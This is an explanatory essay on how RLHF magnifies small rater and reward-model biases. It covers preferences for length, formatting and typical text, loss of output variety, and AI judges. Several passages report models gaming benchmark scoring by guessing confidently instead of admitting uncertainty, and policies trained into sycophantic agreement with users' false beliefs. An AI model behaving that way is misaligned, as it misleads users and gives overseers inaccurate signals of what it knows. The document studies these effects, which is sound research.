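Rater preferences may be only part of the reason models seldom admit ignorance. Some corrections for length bias can also make a model overconfident, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, attribute much of the problem to benchmarks. They argue that models first learn falsehoods because base training can't always distinguish facts from plausible errors, and then keep guessing because most tests give higher scores to models that guess.

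The arithmetic is simple. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a probability p of being right expects p points from a guess and zero from abstaining, so it should guess even when p is 1%. If the test instead deducts c points for a wrong answer, the expected score from guessing is

p − c × (1 − p)

Guessing has a positive expected score only when p, the chance of being right, is greater than c/(1 + c), where c is the deduction for a wrong answer. With a one-point deduction, as in Zhou and colleagues' game with Marvin, guessing is worthwhile when p is above 50%, and a three-point deduction raises that threshold to 75%.

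*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight well-known benchmarks that grade answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for expressing uncertainty. They include GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, which test expert knowledge, and SWE-bench, which tests programming. Kalai and colleagues argue that adding more tests for hallucination won't help much while such benchmarks dominate the leaderboards, and that the benchmarks' makers should change the scoring instead.

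A benchmark affects a model only when developers use it to choose between versions or to decide what to train for next. The same arithmetic applies more directly to training that rewards only a correct final answer, as automatic checks on mathematics often do. A model trained this way can learn to guess even if no human rater disliked hedged answers.

The benchmark explanation and the rater explanation are compatible but cover different cases. Benchmark scoring can't explain why Arena's voters reject refusals, or why crowdworkers overlook mistakes in authoritative prose. But the difference between 4.47% and 5.02% in Zhou and colleagues' data is weak evidence for blaming raters for every confident guess. Benchmarks are a more natural explanation for guessing on short factual questions, where a grader can mark the answer right or wrong, but they are less relevant to requests for advice or conversation,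 which have no answer key.

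## How does a slight tilt in the labels become a strong habit in the model?

The policy's training objective magnifies small differences in score. If raters pick the longer answer 57% of the time, the chatbot can therefore learn to write the longer answer nearly every time, even when the reward model captures their preference exactly.

### The arithmetic of a small gap

In the Paris example, the longer answer leads by 0.28 (0.282 before rounding). With a KL coefficient of 0.1, the ideal policy multiplies its odds by

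exp(0.282 / 0.1) ≈ 17

If the starting model was equally likely to write either answer, the trained model would write the longer one 94% of the time.

The reward gap between two answers is the logarithm of the raters' odds, so training multiplies the model's original odds by the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. With β at 1, two answers that started equally likely would end at 57% and 43%, matching the raters' choices. With β at 0.1, the odds of 57 to 43 are raised to the tenth power, which would make the long answer about 17 times as likely as the short one. Ten raters choosing independently would also be about 17 times as likely to all pick the long answer as to all pick the short one.

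| β | Odds multiplied by | Final share, starting from 50% | Final share, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 57% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 64% | 1.7% |
| 0.1 | 17 | 94% | 14% |
| 0.05 | 281 | 99.6% | 74% |

The same rule amplifies differences in quality. Suppose 60% of raters would prefer the short answer if length had no effect. Its quality advantage is then 0.41, which outweighs the long answer's length advantage of 0.28. With β at 0.1, the long answer's share falls from 50% to about 23%. A small bias therefore matters most when the answers are almost equally good.

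These figures are for the ideal policy. Some developers stop training early or rescale the scores, so a published β alone doesn't show how strong the effect was.

The result is also very sensitive to errors in measuring the tilt. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* analyses about 50,000 votes, cast up to June 2026 by people in Britain and the United States who had talked to two anonymous models. A language model scored the conversations for sycophancy and other features. Each standard deviation of extra sycophancy multiplied the odds of winning by 1.33, almost exactly the gap in the Paris example. Adjusting for the strength of the models reduced this figure to 1.12. With β at 0.1, the unadjusted figure would raise the probability of a sycophantic answer from 50% to 95%, and the adjusted one would raise it to 76%.

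Prolific's explanation for the difference, that weak models happen to be sycophantic, is doubtful because such models would lower the unadjusted figure rather than raise it. Achieving the user's goal had a larger adjusted effect, at 1.28, and longer answers had no advantage. Newer models in the study were no more sycophantic than older ones, so a tilt in the votes doesn't have to end up in the models developers release.

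### Sharpening towards the typical

Typicality bias has a special consequence because the feature that raters favour is the probability of the text. Zhang and colleagues put their reward equation, u + α ln p + ε, into the formula for the ideal policy. If the base model that measures typicality is also the starting model, then

π* = p × exp((u + α ln p + ε)/β) / Z

The middle term, exp(α ln p/β), is the same as p raised to the power α/β. The constant Z absorbs the noise ε, which leaves

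π* ∝ p^γ × exp(u/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes γ larger than 1, so among equally useful answers, those that were already common become more likely at the expense of the rest. For example, if a base model has three equally funny jokes about coffee, the one it already produces most often becomes even more likely.

| | Base model | γ = 2 | γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most typical joke | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
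| Second joke | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Least typical joke | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Chance that two users get the same joke | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

For γ = 2, the calculation squares the three probabilities to get 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, then divides each by their sum, 0.38. An α of 0.4 and a β of 0.1 would give a γ of 5. With those values, the least typical joke would have to be funny enough to win 61% of comparisons between equally typical jokes to become as common as the most typical one.

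Inserting the HelpSteer estimate of 0.57 for α, with a β of 0.1, would give a γ of 6.7. But that estimate applies to the average log-probability per token, not to the total. For answers of n tokens, the matching exponent is

γ = 1 + α/(nβ)

The exponent is only 1.03 for a 200-token answer and 1.29 for a 20-token joke. Even 1.03 has some effect, because the total log-probabilities of long answers can be far apart. If two 200-token answers differ by 0.1 in average log-probability, the odds of the more typical one rise by a factor of 1.8, which is noticeable but far smaller than the collapse that an exponent of 6.7 implies.

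The derivation also uses the same model as the starting point for RLHF and as the measure of typicality. RLHF usually starts from a fine-tuned model, whose most likely answers may differ from the base model's. The bias would then pull the policy towards answers that are typical for the base model, and variety could increase for a while if the starting model already gave some other answer nearly every time.

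### When does agreement increase?

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, ask when a bias among raters makes a policy more likely to endorse a user's false belief. They divide the possible answers to a prompt into those that agree with the user and those that correct the error. In the notation used here (their own β is the inverse of the KL coefficient), training changes the share of agreeing answers by

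p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the share of agreeing answers before training, m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) among them, and m₀ is the same average among the corrections. Everything except m₁ − m₀ is positive, so agreement increases exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀.

If β is large, training changes the model only slightly and exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. The condition is then that agreeing answers have the higher average reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia trace this difference in reward back to the labels. For each pair of one agreeing answer and one correction, they consider the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing one. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices and there is plenty of data, the average of those log-odds over all pairs equals the gap in average reward. If it fits badly, a positive average may not be enough, because the average has to exceed a margin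 that depends on the size of the misfit.

Under gentle training, sycophancy can fall even though raters usually prefer agreement. The paper proves this by construction, and an example with numbers shows how it works. Suppose every correction scores 0. Nine-tenths of the agreeing answers are tactful and beat a correction 60% of the time, so they score 0.41. The other tenth are absurd and win only 1% of the time, so they score −4.60. Agreeing answers win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average score is −0.09, so gentle training makes agreement rarer.

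This counterexample offers limited reassurance, because the average score determines whether agreement rises or falls only when β is above about 10. When β is 0.1, the policy stops writing the absurd answers and concentrates on the tactful ones, so agreement rises from 50% to 98%.

Strong training can also have the opposite effect. In another of the paper's constructions, every agreeing answer scores 1, nearly all corrections score 0, and a few corrections score much higher. If one correction in a hundred scores 3, agreement rises from 50% to 70% at a β of 1 but almost disappears at a β of 0.1. With a small β, the result depends mainly on which group contains the highest-scoring answers, and much less on how raters score a typical answer.

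When the starting model almost never agrees with a false claim, p(1 − p) is near zero, and Shapira and colleagues argue that this practically eliminates the effect. That is true only if the reward gap is modest. In the table for the Paris example, an answer that starts at 1% can reach 14% with a reward gap of 0.28, and halving β raises this to 74%.

One test of how often real reward models favour agreement used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a correct one. For each prompt, public reward models scored 64 generated answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts, so the models favoured correction on most of them.

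Shapira and colleagues next had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. With more answers to choose from, sycophancy increased on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and decreased on the others. This supports the theory, but it isn't a demanding test, since picking the highest-scoring answer will tend to select whichever kind the reward favours. The experiment also starts from finished reward models, so it can't show that raters caused the gaps in reward. They suspect the problem is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, as on Arena, but they have not tested this.

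### Length in early RLHF experiments

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found in *A Long Way to Go* that longer answers accounted for much of what RLHF achieved in some small open models. They trained Llama models with 7 billion parameters on three datasets. Only the WebGPT comparisons contained raters' direct choices between two answers. The Stack labels came from upvotes on technical questions, and the RLCD labels came from instructing a model to write good and bad replies.

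Raters preferred the longer answer in 55.7% of the WebGPT pairs. Yet among answers to the same prompt, the reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72. After reinforcement learning, the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230.

The researchers measured how much of the increase in reward came from length by sorting answers into bands of 20 tokens and comparing scores before and after training within each band. Improvement within bands made up 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where answers were already close to the length limit. The WebGPT figure is uncertain because few answers from before and after training fell in the same band. When the researchers raised the KL coefficient on WebGPT from 0.04 to 0.12, answers grew to only 120 tokens and the within-band share rose to 15%, so length still accounted for most of the gain.

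Labels that favour the longer answer 55.7% of the time can lead to a correlation of 0.72 between score and length, because correlation measures how consistently scores rise with length, not how much they rise with each extra token. If a network learns little else, even a weak length effect will dominate its scores. This seems to have happened here, as the reward model predicted only 61.5% of held-out WebGPT choices, not much better than always picking the longer answer. It gave the two answers nearly equal scores on most training pairs. When it was confident, it mostly favoured the longer answer, and it did so in the great majority of its confident mistakes.

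Singhal and colleagues then discarded the learned reward and paid the policy only for approaching a target length. The result did almost as well.

| Dataset | Wins against the starting model, learned reward | Wins against the starting model, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 63% | 64% |

The judges were OpenAI models standing in for people, and they may have favoured long answers themselves. But this can't fully explain the WebGPT result, because answers from the model trained for length averaged only 118 tokens, while the longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won just 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discourages repetition, so the policy has to lengthen its answers by adding description. If so, rewarding length alone also improved the answers in other ways. These models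 and reward models were weak by current standards, so the percentages are a poor guide to newer systems.

### Less than 1% of the data

A reward model can also learn a preference from very few examples. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, removed answers containing lists or bold text from UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4. They then added pairs of answers that differed only in formatting and always marked the formatted one as chosen. The table shows how often the resulting reward models preferred formatted answers in 200 test pairs for each feature.

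| Biased pairs added | Preferred the list | Preferred the bold text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

For lists, about one pair in 700 was enough to produce most of the effect. But the added labels were unanimous, and the researchers had removed the examples that could have contradicted them. The experiment therefore shows how little data is needed to teach a consistent preference, not how a reward model responds to a 57% tilt. The effect depends on how one-sided the labels are in pairs that differ in the feature. The remaining pairs contain little information about it, so a feature can be rare in a dataset and still have a large effect on the reward.

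The team then used its reward models to train policies. DPO increased the use of lists and bold text in a version of Llama 3 that already tended to use them, even when the reward model had seen no biased pairs. For each prompt, the reward model ranked five answers, and the best and worst became the training pair. This ranking turns a slight preference into a consistent one. Raters with a gap of 0.28 choose the longer answer 57% of the time, but a reward model that has learned the same gap ranks that answer higher every time.

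Formatting increased more when the policy kept writing new answers during training for the reward model to score. One such method, iterative DPO, also replaced the reference model with the latest policy after each round, so the KL penalty no longer kept the policy close to its starting point. If each round reached its ideal policy and used the same reward, three rounds at a β of 0.1 would multiply the odds in the Paris example by 17 three times, or by about 4,700 in total. Reinforcement learning also increased formatting more than ordinary DPO, but its KL coefficient started at 0.01 instead of 0.1, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing new answers.

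### People and reward models on the same pairs

So far, we have assumed that the reward model copies the raters' preferences, either faithfully or with exaggeration. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* by giving people and reward models the same counterfactual pairs for length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness.

For each feature, the team had GPT-4o answer 100 questions. GPT-4o then rewrote each answer to have more of the feature, and rewrote that version to have less. The team compared the two rewrites, rather than a rewrite with the original, so that traces of rewriting would appear on both sides. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Arena. For sycophancy, the team generated questions in which the user expresses an opinion, and for vagueness it used questions about language research.

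Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Workers from Prolific judged four of the features, while the researchers judged vagueness themselves because it required expert knowledge. The four reward models were public and trained on the Skywork preference data.

| Feature | People chose the version with more of it | Reward models chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
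| Vagueness | less often than the reward models | about 61% |
| Structure | about as often as the reward models | 89.5% |
| Sycophancy | more often than the reward models | less often than people |

Across the five features, a feature's presence had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a strong reward model's. For length alone, the correlations were −0.09 and +0.67. These correlations don't match the percentages well. If each pair has one version with the feature and one without, a choice rate of 33.7% implies a correlation of −0.33, and 60.1% implies +0.20. The reported correlations must therefore come from a different calculation or selection of models, and the percentages are easier to interpret.

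The human figures are also uncertain. The team excluded ties and three-way splits, which left only 89 length pairs and a margin of error of about ten points. Majority voting also exaggerates a tilt. If the raters judged independently and every pair was alike, a 33.7% majority rate would mean that individuals chose the longer version about 39% of the time. Even so, the difference from the reward models' 60.1% is probably real.

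Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models amplify subtle patterns in their training data. Structure might be an example, since the training labels favoured it 65.5% of the time and the reward models 89.5%. But part of that increase comes from counting which response gets the higher score and ignoring the size of the difference. A reward model that had perfectly learned a constant 65.5% preference would score the structured version higher in every pair, so it would be counted as favouring structure 100% of the time. People in the experiment favoured structure about as often as the reward models did, so there is no clear error to explain.

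Amplification doesn't explain the reward models' preference for length, because amplifying a mild dislike would only make it stronger. The training labels don't explain it either, since their correlation with length was also weakly negative in a sample of 2,500 training pairs. The evidence on jargon is less clear. The labels favoured it 54.4% of the time, but people in the experiment strongly disliked it, and the reward models were almost neutral. The reward models favoured sycophancy less than people did.

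The most plausible explanation for the length bias is that the reward models learned a rule that works on ordinary answers and applied it to padding. GPT-4o was instructed to make an answer longer and change nothing else. In ordinary data, a longer answer often contains another example or a step that a shorter one omits, and a model that rewards this thoroughness may also reward empty words. An overall correlation near zero can hide this, because length may help on some prompts and hurt on others. People may also have noticed the padding more easily because the two answers were otherwise the same.

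The reward models may instead have made no error in learning. The Skywork labels come from a mixture of sources, so the models may have copied AI judges that favor length more than people do. To separate these explanations, researchers could have one group of people label both the training pairs and the counterfactual pairs, then train a reward model only on that group's labels. If it still preferred the padded versions, the preference would have arisen during training.

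The size of such errors probably varies between reward models. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites earlier research in which bias amplification depended on model capacity, the amount of data and training time, and did not change steadily as the dataset grew. More careful raters could reduce a preference that comes from the labels but may do little about one the reward model acquires by overgeneralising. The policy will magnify either kind because it responds only to the score.

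## How much of this comes from raters rather than other parts of training?

A chatbot may favour familiar or long answers for reasons unrelated to its raters. The base model may already have the tendency, the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning may teach it, or the preference labels may come from an AI judge instead of people. This doesn't affect direct evidence about people, such as the typicality estimate from HelpSteer, which uses raters' own scores. But researchers often infer what raters liked from what a reward model or chatbot does, and that inference fails if another part of training could have produced the same result.

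### The base model

A reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model, so its scores may reflect what that model learned from ordinary text. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of this in ten public reward models. They had each model score every possible one-token reply to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" There were about 128,000 such replies for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2. They then asked about the "best" and the "worst" thing ever.

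More common English words tended to get higher scores, which the researchers compare to the mere-exposure effect. But pleasant words are also more common, as Zajonc had noted, so they repeated the analysis, adjusting for how positive or negative each word is. The table shows how many of the ten models gave significantly higher scores to more common words.

| Question | Before adjusting for sentiment | After adjusting for sentiment |
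|---|---|---|
| Best thing ever | 10 | 2 |
| Greatest thing ever | 8 | 5 |
| Worst thing ever | 7 | 8 |

The counts move in different directions because of the way familiarity and pleasantness overlap. Without the adjustment, a regression gives

apparent effect of frequency = real effect of frequency + (effect of pleasantness × extra pleasantness of common words)

Suppose each step up in frequency has a real effect of 0.1 on the score and comes with 0.2 units of extra pleasantness. If a unit of pleasantness raises the score by 0.5 when the question is about the best thing, the apparent effect of frequency is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2, double the real one. If a unit of pleasantness lowers the score by 0.5 when the question is about the worst thing, the apparent effect is zero.

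Most of the apparent preference for familiar words in the "best" question was therefore probably a preference for pleasant ones. The "worst" question is a better test because a pleasant word is a bad answer there, so the two preferences have opposite effects. Eight models still favoured common words on that question. Ordinary preference data contain few prompts of this kind, so studies of raters could also mistake a preference for pleasantness for a preference for familiarity. For example, the HelpSteer estimate matches answers on correctness but not on tone, so some stock phrases may win because they are friendly.

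These counts are only a rough guide. "Best" and "greatest" are nearly the same question, and the models' scores for them were highly correlated, yet the adjusted counts are 2 and 5. Lists of words rated for sentiment also cover only part of the vocabulary, so the adjusted analysis may have had fewer words to work with when testing for an effect. Frequency also does not fully determine a word's score. One Gemma-based model put "sonder" near the top, a word that a writer coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own.

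Christian and colleagues suggest that the preference for common words carries over from the base models. Their data can't confirm this, because all ten reward models had also learned from preference labels, and those labels could contain the same bias.

In a later experiment, reported in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) changed the base model but kept the preference data and training settings the same. They trained one reward model from a small Llama model and another from a small Gemma model, using about 77,000 preference pairs for each. They compared how the two ranked words for "agency" (individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills") and "communion" (relationships, such as "love" and "friends").

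Although both models were trained on identical labels, the Llama-based model ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based model did, and the Gemma-based model ranked communion words higher. The difference was largest at the start of training and shrank over the first 4,000 steps, but then stopped shrinking.

Training on more labels reduced the differences between reward models built on different base models. With a second dataset, about 100,000 pairs removed most of the difference between Llama and Gemma, but a reward model built on Qwen, a Chinese model family, still differed from both. Two public reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, although their training method is designed to preserve some of what the base model learned.

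The starting models in this experiment had already gone through post-training at Meta and Google, so their leanings could have come from those companies' raters. Christian and colleagues therefore checked the base models, which had been trained only to predict text. The base models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave to agency and communion words.

This is strong evidence that a reward model can keep preferences that its labels don't contain. But the experiment concerned values, not length, hedging or flattery. Comparing base models also shows only how they differ. Every base model learns to give common text a high probability, so if all of them passed a preference for common text to their reward models, the comparison wouldn't show it.

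An inherited preference of this kind would be hard to distinguish from typicality bias among raters. Suppose the reward model adds λ × ln p to its scores because of its base model, on top of the α × ln p that it learns from raters. With the same simplifications as before, the exponent that sharpens the policy becomes

γ = 1 + (α + λ)/β

Only the sum of α and λ matters. Even if raters had no typicality bias, a positive λ would still make the most common jokes more common. A loss of variety after RLHF therefore isn't enough to show that raters prefer typical text.

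### Example answers

A model's answers can become less varied during supervised fine-tuning, before anyone has compared two answers. The Allen Institute for AI published its Olmo 3 models at each stage of training, so researchers can see when this happens. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) had 7-billion-parameter versions write 16 answers to each prompt in 15 sets of tasks, from mathematics to short stories. They measured variety as the average distance in meaning between answers to the same prompt.

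The researchers followed three lines of training. The Think models reason at length before answering, the Instruct models answer directly, and the RL-Zero models were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. The table gives each stage's change in variety as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
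|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Think's example answers came from only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while Instruct's came from a broader mix that included several versions of GPT. Karouzos and colleagues argue that this narrower range of sources explains Think's larger early loss.

The two lines are not independent, though, because the developers started Instruct's fine-tuning from the Think model, which had already lost 62% of its variety. The broader examples then restored some of that variety, leaving a 38% loss. This makes the case for broad examples look stronger, but retraining a collapsed model might also have its own effects.

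DPO had only a small effect in the Think line, but earlier stages had already removed most of that line's variety. Think had 38% of its original variety left when DPO began and lost about a tenth of that, while Instruct had 62% left and lost more than a third. The two lines finished at almost the same level, so the small effect in Think doesn't mean that preference training is harmless.

Some of the lost variety was not worth keeping, because it came from the many ways a base model can get an answer wrong. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 83% of the loss remained on a test of following instructions and about 60% on mathematics, but less than 10% on one of the programming tests. Stories have no wrong answers to exclude, and in story writing the Think and Instruct models lost 63% of the base model's variety. An AI judge still preferred their stories to the base model's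 more than 97% of the time. The Think model's stories became more alike in meaning, although its vocabulary became more varied.

It would be natural to blame human raters for the losses at the DPO stage, but *Olmo 3*'s preference pairs did not come from human comparisons. *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' technical report, describes how they made them:

- For the Think model, a large model (Qwen3 32B) wrote every chosen answer and a very small one (Qwen3 0.6B) wrote every rejected answer. Nobody judged the individual pairs.
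- For the Instruct model, they made some pairs in the same way and had a GPT model judge answers for others, with the worst answer always becoming the rejected one.
- They also added artificial conversations of several turns, in which a stronger model wrote the chosen final reply and a weaker model the rejected one.

Instruct's 23-point loss therefore shows that preference training can reduce variety without human labels. It doesn't show how much variety the same model would have lost if trained on human labels. Human raters may also have influenced the result indirectly, because the models that wrote and judged the answers had themselves been post-trained and may have learned earlier raters' preferences.

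A length bias appeared in these pairs too. The larger model wrote longer answers than the smaller one, and the GPT judge tended to prefer longer answers, so the chosen answers were significantly longer. Models trained on the pairs became much wordier, which could be mistaken for evidence that human raters like long answers. The developers then removed chat pairs whose answers differed by more than 100 tokens.

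Other experiments support the idea that example answers alone can reduce variety. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on example answers without any preference labels. The more examples they used, and the more closely a model fitted them, the less varied its output became.

They then tried to preserve variety by teaching models, from the start of training, to write a short list of topics, people and actions before each text. During fine-tuning, they blocked updates to how the model chose those lists but let it learn how to write the answer. On a story-writing test, this closed about 85% of the gap in variety between a fine-tuned model and its base model. This suggests that ordinary fine-tuning reduces variety because it teaches the model to write about the limited range of subjects in the examples as well as to write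 well.

Fine-tuning doesn't have to reduce variety, however. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) measured the chance that two answers to the same question match. They divided the chance for a model by the chance for people, so a ratio of 1 means the model's answers are as varied as people's.

On questions from three large social surveys, three of the four models they tested started with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After enough fine-tuning on real people's responses, all four came close to 1. On programming problems some models started out more varied than human programmers, with ratios as low as 0.74, and fine-tuning made them less so. A theorem in the paper explains why variety has to approach the human level if fine-tuning succeeds:

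|difference in the chance of a match| ≤ √KL(people ‖ model)

If the divergence is 0.01, for example, the two probabilities can differ by at most 0.1. Fine-tuning copies the variety of its examples, so two million answers from two models can narrow a model's output, while fewer answers from many people might widen it.

There is less evidence on whether example answers teach other tendencies, such as agreeing with users. Yang, Zehr and colleagues found that the preference stage often didn't increase sycophancy. Sycophancy may therefore have a cause earlier in training, but this finding doesn't show what it is.

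### AI judges

Many developers save money by using a language model instead of a human rater to compare answers. Its labels look like a person's in the finished dataset, so its biases are easy to mistake for human ones.

AI judges usually favour length more than people do. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had 15 experienced annotators compare 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, averaging 12 minutes per pair. Ten of the twelve AI judges chose the longer answer more often than the annotators did. This may be partly because the annotators were so careful, since they had to write down a reason for every choice. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a comparison of spoken conversations, length bias was 17.3% for AI judges and 12.9% for people, so most of the judges' bias appeared in people as well.

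The difference may be larger for formatting. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports a small test in which two people and five AI judges compared 30 pairs of answers. Each pair had one answer in plain prose and one in Markdown, the markup that produces headings and lists. The two people chose the Markdown version 57% of the time. Four of the AI judges chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often, while GPT-4o's choices were close to the people's. The 57% is based on only 60 human verdicts, so its margin of error is at least 12 points, which makes the smallest gap doubtful but not the largest.

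Judges also seem to favour familiar text more than people do. Researchers usually measure this by perplexity, which is

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

Low perplexity therefore means the same thing as high typicality in the HelpSteer analysis. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) found that the summaries GPT-4 gave top marks had lower perplexity, on average, than those experts gave top marks. GPT-4 also gave lower marks to summaries of high-perplexity documents, but the experts did not. This is a sign of bias, because an unusually written source doesn't in itself make a summary worse.

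Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared LLM judges with Arena voters on the same pairs of answers, drawn from 33,000 conversations. They grouped the pairs by how much the two answers differed in perplexity, then checked how often the judge and the voters chose each answer. Four of the six older open models they tested responded to perplexity more strongly than voters did, as did the newer Llama models in a follow-up test. For most judges, it made little difference whether they had written the answer themselves.

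This comparison tends to understate people's preference for familiar text, because it measures familiarity by each judge's own probabilities. A text that is predictable to the judge may not be especially familiar to a voter. Some of the difference would therefore appear even if people and judges had equally strong preferences for text they found familiar. A fairer test would measure familiarity for people separately, for example by reading time.

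Wataoka and colleagues propose that familiarity also explains why judges prefer their own answers. GPT-4 agreed with voters 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. Later work questions both the explanation and the size of the effect. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that self-preference persisted on a programming test even among the texts most familiar to the judge. According to *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), an average of 89.6% of the self-preference in reproductions of four well-known papers was an artefact of judges being unsure which answer was better.

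AI judges rate ethical refusals far more favourably than Arena's voters do, so their preferences are not just exaggerated human ones. But they still depend partly on human preferences, since most judges are chat models whose developers may have trained them on human feedback. If raters slightly favour long answers and training magnifies this, the resulting model may favour long answers more strongly when it is used as a judge. Its labels then pass the raters' bias on to a new model, even if that model's developers hired no raters themselves.

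### Separating the causes

To measure how much each part of training contributes, researchers would have to vary the base model, the example answers and the source of the labels separately. Each of the studies above varies only some of these. Karouzos and colleagues, for example, compared finished models that differed in both their examples and their preference pairs.

A suitable experiment could use two base models, two sets of example answers (one from a single chatbot and one from many human writers) and three sets of labels for the same pairs of answers. The labels would come from people, an AI judge and coin flips. Running each of the 12 combinations three times to measure chance variation would take 36 training runs.

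The coin flips contain no preferences, so a reward model that learned them perfectly would score the two answers in every pair equally. If it still consistently favoured long or familiar answers, that preference would have to come from the model it started as. Comparing the coin-flip and human versions would show what raters add, and comparing the AI-judge and human versions would show how far the AI judge differs from the raters.

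Even this experiment might not give each cause a single percentage. Suppose narrow examples alone remove 60% of a model's variety, human labels alone remove 40%, and both together remove 65%. The labels account for 40 points if they come first but only 5 if they come second. Averaging the two orders gives the labels 22.5 points and the examples 42.5, which add up to 65, but other ways of dividing the overlap would fit the results equally well. For a developer who always fine-tunes on examples first, the 5 points are the more useful figure because that is how much variety better labels could save.

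The researchers would also need to keep earlier raters' preferences from influencing the experiment. Recent base models were trained on a lot of chatbot text, so at least one base model should be trained only on text written before chatbots became common. The researchers should measure length, tone and hedging as well as variety, in both the reward model and the policy, because a cause that affects one of these traits may not affect another. Story prompts would be a good place to start, since a model can't lose variety on them by learning to avoid wrong answers.

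## Are these preferences mistakes?

Suppose someone newly diagnosed with diabetes asks a chatbot what to eat. One answer lists suitable foods in clinical shorthand. Another gives the same advice in everyday words, adds a few sample meals and acknowledges that the news must be a shock. Most raters would probably choose the second. In the data they would appear to favour familiar wording, length and a pleasant tone, but it would be strange to call their choice a mistake.

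The case for leaving these preferences alone is that a model can serve its users by satisfying them. Detail can save the reader a follow-up question, courtesy makes bad news easier to take in, and plain, familiar prose takes less effort to read. Researchers who hold "quality" fixed and call everything else bias may be leaving out part of what people came for. If so, a developer who corrects the bias replaces the users' taste with its own. Even a weak preference may deserve respect. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) criticize much preference data, but they accept that training on a preference can be defensible if a rater picks one answer over another in 75% of contexts.

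The argument is stronger for matters of taste than for preferences that depend on a false belief. Readers who like long answers for their examples know what they are getting, but those who take length as a sign of accuracy would presumably change their minds if they learned that it isn't. A preference can also work against the reader's interests, and raters may have a preference that the model's users don't share. Researchers can test for these problems by checking whether the preference persists under clear instructions and repeated judgements, whether the preferred answer helps the reader, and whether users share the preference.

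### Instructions and repeated judgements

If raters choose padded or flattering answers out of carelessness, clear instructions should make them do it less. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), three to five raters compared each pair of answers under written guidelines. Raters had to give priority to following the user's instructions, then to correctness, formatting and clarity. They had to favour answers that challenged a false premise, and answers that expressed uncertainty when a question had no definite answer. They also had to penalise verbosity and pick the shorter answer if two were otherwise tied.

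Each rater wrote a reason for the choice. A language model then checked 6,618 of these reasons for the topics they discussed.

| Topic | Share of reasons that discuss it |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 77.5% |
| Correctness | 61.4% |
| Coherence | 30.3% |
| Verbosity or brevity | 23.6% |
| Complexity | 8.0% |
| Style, such as being friendly, engaging or persuasive | 5.9% |
| Sycophantic factors | 1.4% |

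Most of the sycophantic reasons were about matching the user's writing style. Only about 20 reasons, 0.3% of the total, mentioned agreement with the user's stated views.

Wang and colleagues take these figures as a sign that their guidelines kept raters focused on substance, but they had no comparison group without the guidelines. The raters had also just scored both answers on the first five topics in the table, so it was natural for them to explain their choices in those terms. A rater's reason counted as discussing style even if it was a complaint about style. The guidelines may also have encouraged some preference for length, since their example of a slight preference favours the longer of two correct answers, partly for its additional facts.

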